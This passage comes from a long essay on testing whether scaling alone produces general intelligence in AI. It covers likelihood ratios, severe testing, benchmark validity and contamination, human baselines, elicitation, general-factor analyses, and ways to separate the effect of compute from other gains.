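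The theorem also concerns behaving like people, while the fixed-recipe and open-recipe claims concern performing as well as people. A chess program can beat everyone without choosing the moves a person would. The paper also states that if you find an AI system very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". Under that rule, no success could count against applying the theorem to real systems. The scaling claim has the same problem if its supporters respond to every failure by asking for a larger model.

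Other impossibility arguments have different gaps. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour we cannot capture in a model. They also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence, citing contamination and badly built tests. But people cope with the same surroundings without an exact model of them, so the argument depends on showing that a machine would need one.

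*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a problem with the words "any task". All learning methods have the same expected error when averaged over every conceivable task, so a method that does well on some must do badly on others. No system could satisfy the claim in that literal sense, but its proponents can fix the claim by listing skills that people actually have.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit alleged. Human-level language might be impossible to compute, too slow to compute, unlearnable from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the network can represent, or not a computation at all. Surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability. Yann LeCun's argument about world models is one of these, because a large enough network can represent a world model but may not be able to learn one from text.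 Arguments like this are predictions about what networks can learn from data, so experiments can test them.

Guerzhoy also observes that evolution, a physical process, produced people who use language. If no physical process could do that efficiently, either P = NP or life on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good reason to doubt blanket impossibility claims, but it doesn't show that learning from text will work, because evolution had billions of years and no time limit.

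### A critic who set conditions

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, goes further than most critics by naming results that would count against the paper's own thesis. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, proposes 23 separate requirements for general intelligence, including words that connect to things in the world, causal reasoning, and the ability to take part in institutions. Progress on one supposedly doesn't carry over to the others, so scaling alone can't be enough. Five predictions follow, three of which show how the thresholds work:

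- Better grounding, meaning the connection between words and things, won't improve causal reasoning. This prediction fails if scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten model families in the same twelve months.
- No single advance will bring proportional gains in physical and abstract tasks within one model generation. It fails if one model, with the same parameters for both and no special training, makes gains that are within a factor of two of each other.
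- Training that makes cooperation pay for each agent will improve coordination. It fails if such training has no statistically significant advantage in at least five repeated evaluations.

Numbers like these make a dispute much easier to settle, but the first threshold measures the wrong thing. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Stronger models may likewise score higher on both grounding and causal reasoning even if neither helps the other. A better test would be to improve grounding alone and see whether causal reasoning also improves. The third threshold, by contrast, could easily miss a real advantage because it relies on five noisy evaluations.

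None of the predictions has a date. Bakshi also takes the early low scores on ARC-AGI-2 to show that gains from compute don't transfer, although commercial models were solving nearly all of those puzzles months before the paper appeared.

### Likelihood ratios

A high correlation between grounding and causal reasoning would meet Bakshi's condition for failure, but it would be almost as likely if the thesis were true. A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

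odds after = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in the claim, and a model has a 0.3 chance of failing a test if the claim is true and a 0.9 chance if it is false. If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds become 1 to 3 and confidence in the claim falls to 25%. If it passes, the ratio is 0.7/0.1, or 7, and confidence rises to 88%.

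Now suppose the test comes early, when models usually fail even if the claim is true:

| Chance of failure if true | Chance of failure if false | Belief after a failure | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% | 67% |

Models have overcome many earlier limits, which is a reason to use a value of about 0.8 for an early test. That value makes a failure count less against the claim, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence for it. Supporters therefore can't say beforehand that a failure would mean nothing and afterwards that a pass proves the claim.

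The final belief also depends on the starting one. From Patel's 70%, the first kind of failure would lower belief to 44%. Two people who start from different beliefs can still agree on the ratio of the two probabilities, so they should write down those probabilities before the test.

Likelihood ratios from repeated failures can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If each failure is one third as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, three independent failures would lower a 50% probability that the claim is true to about 4%. If three models fail because the same test harness discards their memory, their failures provide little more evidence than one failure would.

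In the first row, a pass moves belief further than a failure does, which seems to contradict the rule that one missing skill refutes an "any skill" claim. This happens because the 0.9 is based on the assumption that if the claim is false, the model will almost certainly lack the skill being tested. But the claim is false if any skill is missing, and the missing skill may not be the one tested.

Suppose the agreed list contains twenty skills and that, if the claim is false, the model lacks exactly one. The test takes place at the full budget and on the final date. It wrongly fails a capable model one time in a hundred and never passes an incapable one. If a random draw picks the skill, the ratios are

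pass: 0.99 / (0.95 × 0.99) = 1.05

failure: 0.01 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.17

Starting again from even odds:

| Who picks the skill | Belief after a pass | Belief after a lasting failure |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 51% | 14% |
| Doubters with an even chance of naming the missing skill | 67% | 2% |

A single pass on a random skill barely supports the claim, while a lasting failure nearly refutes it. The failure has to last because the 0.01 applies only at the full budget, and the 0.8 applies to an early failure. Both outcomes are more informative if doubters choose the skill. One pass on a skill chosen by such doubters would support the claim as much as passes on ten different randomly drawn skills.

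### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a similar requirement without assigning the claim a probability. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2019), she argues that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. If nobody has done anything that could have exposed an error, the claim's survival isn't evidence for it, a situation she calls "bad evidence, no test". A random draw from twenty skills gives the test about a 6% chance of exposing a false claim, so passing it would not count as passing a severe test. The better-informed doubters raise that chance to about 50%.

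Critics' claims also need severe tests. Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles did not test reasoning, because even a perfect reasoner would have failed them.

Mayo distinguishes between how well a claim has been tested and how probable it is. Someone could reasonably think the open-recipe claim is 70% likely based on its record and still say it has never passed a severe test, because nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from increased scale.

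The severity of a test also depends on what the testers would have reported if the results had been different. Suppose a company runs twenty independent tests, each with a 0.7 chance of a pass if the claim is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false, and publishes one pass. Judged by itself, that pass would raise belief in the claim from 50% to 88%. But the chance of at least one pass in twenty is 88% even if the claim is false, so knowing only that there was at least one should raise belief to about 53%. If a doubter runs the same tests and publishes one failure, that is even weaker evidence, because at least one failure in twenty is almost certain whether the claim is true or false.

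## Building test items that measure the intended skill

A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the test items used to estimate it. In the first worked example, a model had a 0.1 chance of passing if the claim was false, so a pass raised belief in the claim from 50% to 88%. If leaked answers raise that chance to 0.5 and nothing else changes, a pass raises belief only to 58%. Bad items can also cause a capable model to fail.

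Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the skill it is meant to measure. They have used the idea since the 1950s because they can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to infer them from answers to questions. AI researchers later ran into the same problem.

### Define the skill and say why the items need it

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found at least one weakness in nearly all of them.

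| Fault | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 22% |
| A definition that other researchers would dispute | 48% of those with a definition |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures it | 47% |
| No comparison with people | 68% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84% |

The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so practice may have improved since.

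GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, was meant to measure reasoning, but a model also has to understand the story in each problem and do the sums. A definition of the intended skill has to settle whether those abilities count as part of it. Bean and colleagues think GSM8K measures school mathematics reasonably well, but are warier of treating the score as evidence of general logical reasoning. They would let the model answer with an expression such as 3 × 14 + 5 and have the scoring program calculate it, so that a slip in multiplication doesn't count as bad reasoning.

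For the board-game test proposed earlier, a designer could define the skill as working out good play from printed rules and ten recorded games. The items would assume that players who understand the rules can predict the result of a move in positions they have never seen, while players who don't will fall back on habits from other games. The designer can check this on people before testing any model. Volunteers who read the rules should beat volunteers who didn't, and they should play worse if the designer secretly gives them the rules of a different game.

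The items should also cover the whole skill. Questions from a competition that bans calculators, for example, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them doesn't predict how a model performs on problems with awkward numbers. The designer of the board-game test could list the ways games differ (hidden information, chance, the number of pieces) and draw games at random from each combination.

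### Keep the items out of the training data

Contamination is especially harmful in a test of scale, because a leak that helps large models more than small ones will make scores rise with size even if the skill doesn't. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), larger models have more capacity to memorise text word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination, and that altered copies of test items can help a model almost as much as exact ones.

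Researchers have several ways to detect contamination. One, called dataset inference, relies on the fact that models tend to predict text slightly better if they have trained on it. The effect is too small to detect in a single item, so the tester combines a thousand or more and compares the result with that for items the model certainly never saw. Both sets must contain the same kind of item, because if the unseen items are harder to predict, the method will wrongly flag a model that never trained on the benchmark. Another method, CoDeC, shows the model one benchmark item before having it predict a second. The first item usually improves the prediction if the benchmark is unfamiliar, but has little effect or even makes the prediction worse if the model has memorised the benchmark.

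Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried these methods and a variant of dataset inference on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. In one experiment where they knew exactly which texts the models had trained on, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, while CoDeC reported contamination every time and so was right in 16. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that methods that look for matching text become unreliable when someone has paraphrased the items, and that a clean result can't rule out a later leak. Detection is therefore useful as a supplementary check, but test designers have to rely mainly on preventing leaks.

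People can write new items after a model's training cutoff. This is slow and expensive (the ARC Prize Foundation had to set up a small game studio for ARC-AGI-3), and an item stays new only until its first use. A newly written item may also be an old one with superficial changes.

A program can generate items from rules far more cheaply, and can usually check the answers too. But a developer can write a similar program and train a model on millions of lookalikes, as the foundation suspects happened with its earlier puzzles. Items that differ in their underlying rules are safer than items that differ only in names and numbers.

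Testers can also keep items private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 are private. But mistakes in private items are harder to find. Outsiders could inspect Apple's puzzles, which is how they discovered that some were impossible. Testing a commercial model also means sending the items to its developer's servers, so someone both sides trust has to look after them.

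A tester who trains the models can avoid most of these problems by choosing every training document, as Berglund's group did with its invented celebrities. That is affordable for small models but not for a run of 10^27 operations.

### Add controls that a shortcut would fail

New items can still be solvable without the intended skill, as some of the Winograd schemas were, so it is safer to build simple programs that use only the suspected shortcuts and measure how well they score on the items.

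For the board games, the designer could test a player that moves at random, one that captures whenever it can, and the same AI model without the rules. If any of them wins about as often as the model with the rules, the game doesn't measure what the model learned from the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, which also tried random players on its games, released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people. There is good reason to ignore public scores, since a program can get a perfect one without understanding the games.

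Another useful control is to reverse one rule, such as changing the aim of a game from capturing the opponent's pieces to losing one's own. A model that relies on patterns learned from chess or draughts will do well in the first version and badly in the second, so the designer should give credit only for success in both. Requiring success on every version also reduces credit for lucky guesses on two-choice questions. Random guessing gets one question right half the time, but all four related versions right only about 6% of the time.

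Designers also need the opposite control, an easy item that anyone with the skill should pass. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) warns against making a test harder by bundling many simple tasks into one. A model that gets 95% of sums right will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, even though none of the sums is harder. If it fails the bundle but passes the single sums, its problem is reliability over long answers. That may matter a great deal, but a test that measures it should be named accordingly.

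### Test people on the same items

"Human level" depends heavily on the conditions under which people take the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people 960 questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks. People got 66.9% right when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. They got 81.0% right when they read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 AI models tested beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

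Readers of most benchmark papers can't tell which condition applied. Kang and colleagues checked 101 of these papers and found that 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit. For V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants in Kang and colleagues' study never averaged more than 60.6%. The comparison is rough because the question formats and selections of items differed. Participants also couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens, so a model that outscored them may only have had a better view.

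The human comparison group should also suit the skill being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This suits a claim about ordinary cognitive skills. A claim about proving theorems should be tested against mathematicians, since most adults would score zero.

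Ten people are enough to show that an item is solvable, but too few to estimate how hard it is. If five of ten solve it, the true share of people who can solve it could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If 50 of 100 do, the range is about 40% to 60%. An average over many items is less uncertain, but if the same ten people attempt all of them, we still learn little about the wider population.

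People and models should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often get practice trials as well, while models get none. Human participants should be paid for what the score rewards, which they weren't in ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline should include people who give up, unless the claim is only about matching those who succeed.

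*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) already provides a usable reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and resources, how the testers recruited them, and how the participants' test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with the whole standard and found that they included many of its details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely.

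### Give the model its best chance, then fix the rules

Someone who wants to show that a model lacks a skill first has to make a serious attempt to get the model to use it, which evaluators call elicitation. Scores on both SCAN and the ARC games rose sharply when people changed only the prompt or the harness.

Test conditions that suit one model can lower another's score. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave models the same pattern puzzles in two formats. GPT-5 scored 54% when it chose from eight answers and 60.5% when it had to write its own, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5%. Longer reasoning didn't always help either, as the four models that could be run with or without it did better on the multiple-choice version without it. Results also varied between identical runs. On one memory game, Gemini 2.5 Pro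 averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have been badly misleading.

A fair procedure would let proponents of the claim tune the prompt, reasoning budget and general tools on practice items, because they have the strongest incentive to find what works. They would have a fixed allowance of money and staff time. They would then freeze the settings, and the testers would run the hidden items several times. If the test compares model sizes, each size should get the same allowance, because a large model that engineers have tuned for months will beat an untuned small one for reasons unrelated to size.

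The claim being tested determines what counts as part of the model. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They acknowledge that this makes a model seem more intelligent when someone improves its harness, just as a person can seem cleverer with a calculator. Their approach suits the open-recipe claim, but testing the fixed-recipe claim requires a score for the trained model with as little added software as possible.

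When a model's score depends on the test conditions, the testers should publish every condition they tried and the resources each one used. They should also say beforehand which condition will decide the result. For a claim about what a model can do, that should be the best condition within the agreed limits. Picking the best score after seeing the hidden results would make the result depend on luck.

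### A missing skill or an incidental demand?

Even with good elicitation, a model can fail a test item because of auxiliary task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the skill being tested. Developmental psychologists see this problem in young children, who may understand something but fail the test because they don't follow the question or can't remember all its parts.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of task demands by testing the same knowledge in two ways. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding version, the model had to write down the price of the coat. In the easier version, they checked whether it gave the correct answer ($1.50) a higher probability than the tempting one ($3). For grammar, they either asked the model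 which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

Models did worse in the demanding versions, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. As models grow, their scores may rise partly because they get better at following the question, so a skill that small models already had can seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. Comparisons of model sizes should therefore include a version with low demands. This isn't always possible when the version relies on a model's probabilities, because outsiders can't always see them for commercial models. A version that offers a choice between two answers is also easier to get right by guessing.

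Later work has found similar effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a base model that couldn't answer a false-belief test in the required format but still assigned the correct continuation a higher probability. In a search game, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when Haznitrama's group gave it pictures of boxes and a full record of its moves, and 0.989 when they added a text description of the pictures. They conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, but difficulty reading the pictures would explain the improvement just as well.

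A tester can distinguish these explanations by testing the incidental parts of a task separately. If a task needs a particular output format, the tester should first check that the model can produce it on an easy question, and should allow another attempt after a formatting mistake. The tester should also classify failures. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) gives each poor attempt one of five labels, which separate forfeits from near misses, and finds that forfeits made up a larger share of GPT-5.2's failures than of its rivals' failures. A forfeit can still mean the model didn't know how to do the task, so the tester should next require an answer.

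Defenders of the scaling claim still can't blame every failure on the test. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests a reasonable standard, that a model that fails should still be credited with an ability only if something other than lacking the ability better explains the failure. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have the same trouble with tokens as GPT-3 had with long numbers, but that explanation fails if the model still miscounts when the tester spells the word out. People can also cope with awkward instructions, so a model that can't may have the skill being tested and still fall short of general intelligence.

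### Can one skill stand for general intelligence?

Using one test to represent all the others would save a great deal of work, and there is some basis for doing this in people. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the common factor *g*. A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people's scores on a set of tests.

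Researchers look for such a factor in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the test questions. They measure how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across models, then calculate the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation. Haznitrama's group found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the factor has changed over time. He collected 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the scores were missing, so each calculation uses only some of them. The share explained by the first factor depends on which models and benchmarks go in:

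| Models released | Benchmarks | Number of models | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 4 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 5 | 7 | 77% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as specialisation. While every company was scaling up the same kind of model, all the scores rose together. Then companies began to train for reasoning, code and tool use, and models became good at different things. He thinks general intelligence may be the wrong idea for such systems, and that researchers should ask how many dimensions the models' abilities have.

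The 64% is very weak evidence for this because it comes from four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first factor still explained at least 64% about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. He accepts that he can't confirm a second factor in any period. The fall to 77% is better supported, with seven models in each period, but when he pooled all 19 models with complete scores on the five benchmarks, the first factor explained 90%.

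The correlation between two benchmarks can also fall simply because every good model gets nearly everything right on one of them, so the remaining differences in score are mostly noise. Krakauer points out that this makes an old benchmark useless for analyzing such correlations, and several of his were close to that point by late 2024.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) questions what the general factor represents. Large models do better on nearly everything, so a factor calculated from scores alone may only reflect size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects a few separate abilities, which in turn affect the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than earlier methods based on scaling laws. If Kearns is right, the general factor should weaken once companies put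 compute into reinforcement learning as well as size, so a weaker factor after September 2024 would be little evidence that models had become less general.

A strong factor is weak evidence that scale alone produces general intelligence, because factor analysis only picks up differences between models. If every model scores zero on Brooks's test of finding an object in a bag by touch, the scores don't vary, so the test can't affect the result.

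*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes dropping the search for an underlying intelligence and measuring how widely and reliably a model performs. It defines generality as expected performance over a range of tasks, and recommends also measuring how performance changes with difficulty. This approach suits someone choosing a model to use, but it doesn't suit a test of the fixed-recipe claim, because a model that scores 100% on 19 skills and 0% on the twentieth averages 95%, even though its failure on the twentieth refutes the claim.

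Burnell's group proposes a profile of ten separate skills, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, which would report the share of people a system beats on each. The lowest score matters most. Nobody can complete the profile yet because, the group says, existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows).

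Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for comparing what questions demand, even across tasks that have little in common. The scales cover logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and understanding other minds, among other demands. Each starts at 0, and its top band is "5 or above". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantities. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then estimated 15 models' abilities on the same scales from the questions each could answer, and used the ratings to predict success on individual questions. The predictions were better than those of other methods, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

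They also found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while its reasoning improved most with training to think at length. That fits models' record on the ARC puzzles, although the 15 models they tested are all old by now. Someone who believes that scale alone produces general intelligence could use the demand scales to make a risky prediction. Doubters would choose a task that nobody has used as a benchmark, and independent raters would score its demands. Before any model tried the task, the believer would have to say how large a model must be to pass.

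## Separating scale from other causes and reading the curve

Even if a model passes an unfamiliar test at the size a proponent of the scale claim predicted, its size may not be the reason. By the time a company trains a larger model, its engineers have usually also changed the data, the fine-tuning and the way the model reasons. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, lists what developers focused on each year besides size and pretraining compute: reinforcement learning from human ratings in 2022, fine-tuning with fewer resources in 2023, an extra training stage after pretraining in 2024, and reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers in 2025. Any of these may explain why a 2025 model beats a 2022 model.

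### Ladders, matched pairs and statistics

A scaling ladder is a set of models that differ only in size. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested several ladders on implicature, which is meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. For example, someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. The researchers used 600 such exchanges and usually counted a model as correct if it gave the right ending ("which means no") a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Four OpenAI models from one series scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3%, from smallest to largest. If OpenAI trained all four the same way, the improvement is due to size.

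A ladder of models trained alike at increasing sizes is the most direct test of the fixed-recipe claim, but a flat result is harder to interpret than a rising one. The machine-learning blogger Beren points out that a bigger model improves only if the training objective, data, architecture, optimiser and computing infrastructure all still work at the larger size. A badly chosen learning rate, for example, can stall a large model and make it look as though scale has stopped helping. Testers also have to decide what counts as training the models alike. A larger model that gets the same amount of text as a small one may run short of data, so it's usually fairer to increase model size and data together, as Hoffmann's group recommended.

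In a matched comparison, model size stays the same and one other ingredient changes. Figure did this when it tested Helix 2.5 with and without general pretraining. Ruis and colleagues could do it because Cohere offered a 52-billion-parameter model both before and after fine-tuning on varied instructions. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 65.1% before fine-tuning and 75.4% after. GPT-3 without this fine-tuning scored 68.7%, though it is more than three times as large.

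Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, kept each model's parameters fixed and varied only the length of its thinking. On the same implicature test, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 79.7% without thinking, 84.0% with up to 512 tokens of thinking and 82.0% with no set limit.

The result of a matched comparison may not hold for another training recipe. People usually take "some students passed" to mean that not all did, and Kou and colleagues looked for the training stage at which models stop reading "some" this way. The largest change came during fine-tuning on written-out reasoning in the OLMo-3 family, but during training on preferences between answers in Tülu-3.

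The effect of an ingredient can also depend on size. Take these invented scores:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 40% | 55% |
| New recipe | 45% | 80% |

Going from the old small model to the new large one adds 40 points. Size accounts for 15 of them (38%) if we enlarge the old model before changing the recipe, but 35 (88%) if we change the recipe first. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because 20 of the points appear only when both size and recipe change. Anyone who says progress comes "mainly by growing" therefore has to say which recipe they are growing. The open-recipe sentence proposed earlier specifies the recipe of December 2026, and on these numbers the believer would lose, because size accounts for only 38% of the gain.

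The remaining option is to collect published models and estimate statistically how much each factor contributed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 existing evaluations of models and 2,000 new ones to estimate the best score attainable on six benchmarks for a given amount of pretraining compute. These estimates are useful for planning a budget, but they don't isolate the effect of compute, because companies that can afford the most compute can also afford the best engineers and data. The formula also assumes that scores rise with compute and eventually level off, so it can't detect a skill that gets worse as compute increases.

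Such estimates can depend on very few models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of skill is falling. A commenter noted that dropping two data points moved the result from 1.76 to 1.64. If those are powers of ten, as the title suggests, the estimated yearly gain fell from about 58-fold to 44-fold. The post also had to leave out closed models whose training compute isn't well known outside the company.

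The three designs differ greatly in cost:

| Design | What it costs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling ladder | A training run at every size. If each model uses ten times the compute of the one below, the largest takes 90% of the total | Universities for small models; only the richest companies near 10^27 operations |
| Matched comparison | One extra training run, or just extra answers if the ingredient is a prompt or thinking time | Anyone, for prompts and for fine-tuning open models; only developers, for the pretraining of large ones |
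| Statistical comparison | Testing models that already exist. Zhang's group got nearly the same result with about 20% of the full testing budget | Anyone, though compute figures for closed models are often guesses |

To separate the effect of scale from other causes, a company could train one series of increasingly large models with last year's recipe and another with this year's. It would probably already have most of the smaller models, since developers use small runs to plan large ones.

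### How much of the progress came from compute

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, so researchers usually attribute to it any improvement that compute doesn't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used this method on over 200 models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 each year.

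If the two kinds of gain simply multiply, compute's share of the total is log(growth in compute) divided by log(growth in compute × algorithmic gain). The answer varies widely:

| Growth in compute | Algorithmic gain | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 59% |
| 5-fold a year | 4-fold a year | 54% |
| 5-fold a year | 60-fold a year (catching up with older models) | 28% |
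| 5,000-fold in all | 7.5-fold in all | 81% |

The last row uses figures from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical comparison that separates gains shared by the whole industry from those specific to one company. It attributes 14% to 18% of the differences in performance to the developer. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to get the same result, but the growth in compute still outweighed everything else.

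People who disagree about whether scale alone is enough can each cite a row that suits them, the bottom one for believers and the one above it for doubters. The 60-fold figure measures how few resources a company needs to match last year's best model. Matching the best model is easier than improving on it, so this figure is the least relevant to whether growth will produce new skills. In the other three rows, compute's share is more than half.

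But none of these shares is reliable, because the gains don't simply multiply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that much algorithmic progress improves performance mainly at large scale, as the new recipe did in the invented scores above. It adds that developers may have found such methods because they were scaling up. Someone with little compute has no reason to look for a method that works only with a lot of it, and couldn't check that it worked. If so, some of the gains from better algorithms are indirectly due to scale.

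Much of what people call algorithmic progress may also come from better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should separate data from algorithms, though he admits he offers little detailed evidence. He explains that mathematics is rare in ordinary web text, so a developer who adds a lot of it to the training set gets the same mathematical skill from a much smaller model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality could account for most of the gains. It warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions would change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

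### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, one of Ruis's co-authors, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that more training compute no longer reliably improves performance. In her best-known examples, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with under 5% of the parameters. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that she found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She attributes these gains to techniques such as instruction fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning, which add little training compute.

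Like Chinchilla's win over Gopher, these examples show that parameter count is a poor measure of scale. They show less about compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, despite having 22 times fewer parameters. Beating Falcon with a fifth of the compute still reflects an improvement in method or data, but a much smaller one than the parameter counts suggest.

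A small model may also have learned from a large one. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes distillation, in which developers train a small model to match a large one, for instance on text the large one has written. The small model's compute total doesn't include the compute spent on the large one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller", because it takes a large model to rewrite the training data into an ideal form. A fair comparison should therefore include the large model's compute, or at least a share of it.

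### What reinforcement learning and thinking time buy

Ord's 10,000-to-100 estimate for reinforcement learning against inference compute comes from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to compare the slopes.

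Ord also made a rougher conversion to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. He thinks an equal improvement would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, or a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning only because they started from almost nothing. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds 9% to total training compute. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

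Ord concluded in October 2025 that the gains reinforcement learning could produce with little compute were nearly over and that progress would slow. There is little sign of this so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's index still showed the faster average pace that began with the first reasoning models. That average could hide a recent slowdown, but the jump on ARC-AGI-3 and the new mathematical proofs all came after Ord's forecast. Developers may have found more efficient ways to train, which his extrapolation from o1 and o3 couldn't include.

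His distinction between training and thinking time is still useful for designing a test. If two models differ in both, testers should compare them at several fixed amounts of thinking. Otherwise they may credit a training method with gains that came from longer thinking.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

Even a good ladder produces only a series of scores, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same scores. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as three-digit arithmetic, models scored near zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved abruptly, so nobody could have predicted the improvement from the small models' scores.

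The scoring that Schaeffer's group blamed for many of these jumps is all-or-nothing. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of an error at each step. If the errors are independent, a model with accuracy p per step completes the whole task with probability p^20:

| Compute | Accuracy per step | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% |
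| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last column looks like an ability that switches on at about 100 units of compute. A small test exaggerates this further, because a model with a true success rate of 1% will score zero on 100 items more than a third of the time.

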